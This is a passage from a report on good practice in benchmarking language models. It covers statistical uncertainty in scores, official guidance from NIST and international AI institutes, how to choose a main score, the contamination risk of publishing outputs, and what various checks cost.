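Much of the recent guidance deals with sampling error. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard error of each score, and the paired difference between models with its confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates such figures from per-question scores. According to its documentation paper, a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published statistical methods for measuring uncertainty in benchmark scores, with results for 22 language models on three benchmarks.

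Official guidance on the rest of the process is newer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* set a deadline of March 31, 2026, for comments on a draft guide. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes both how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. Choosing a scorer is part of building an evaluation, and judging a gain is part of interpreting the results, so the six checks address questions that the document mostly leaves open.

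ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to stating the intended use, a draft method for organizations to design tests around their own objectives instead of relying on one test for everyone.

The main objection to reporting several scores is that people want a single number. A leaderboard has to put its systems in some order, and a buyer comparing 20 models won't study two scores and a correlation for each. Benchmark designers can meet this reasonable demand by choosing one main score for a stated use before they see any results. Readers can then use the other scores to see when the order is fragile. If designers don't choose in advance, reporting more scores could make gains harder to trust, because authors could emphasize whichever score favors their system.

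Søgaard and colleagues propose a stricter significance threshold of 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This would prevent many false claims, but researchers would also miss more small, real improvements.

Publishing outputs has a drawback too, since they can reveal test questions and answers that later models might learn in training. Benchmark designers could release outputs for only some of the questions, or give them only to researchers who ask.

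These checks require very different amounts of work and money. A trivial baseline can be a very short program, and rescoring saved outputs with a second string-matching rule takes almost no time or computing. Reading mismatches takes hours of skilled work. Repeated training is the most expensive safeguard. Each full run of the 0.8B model cost about $120 to $140, and Jayadas and colleagues stopped most of their nine runs early to stay within their budget. Few developers could afford even three full training runs of a large model.
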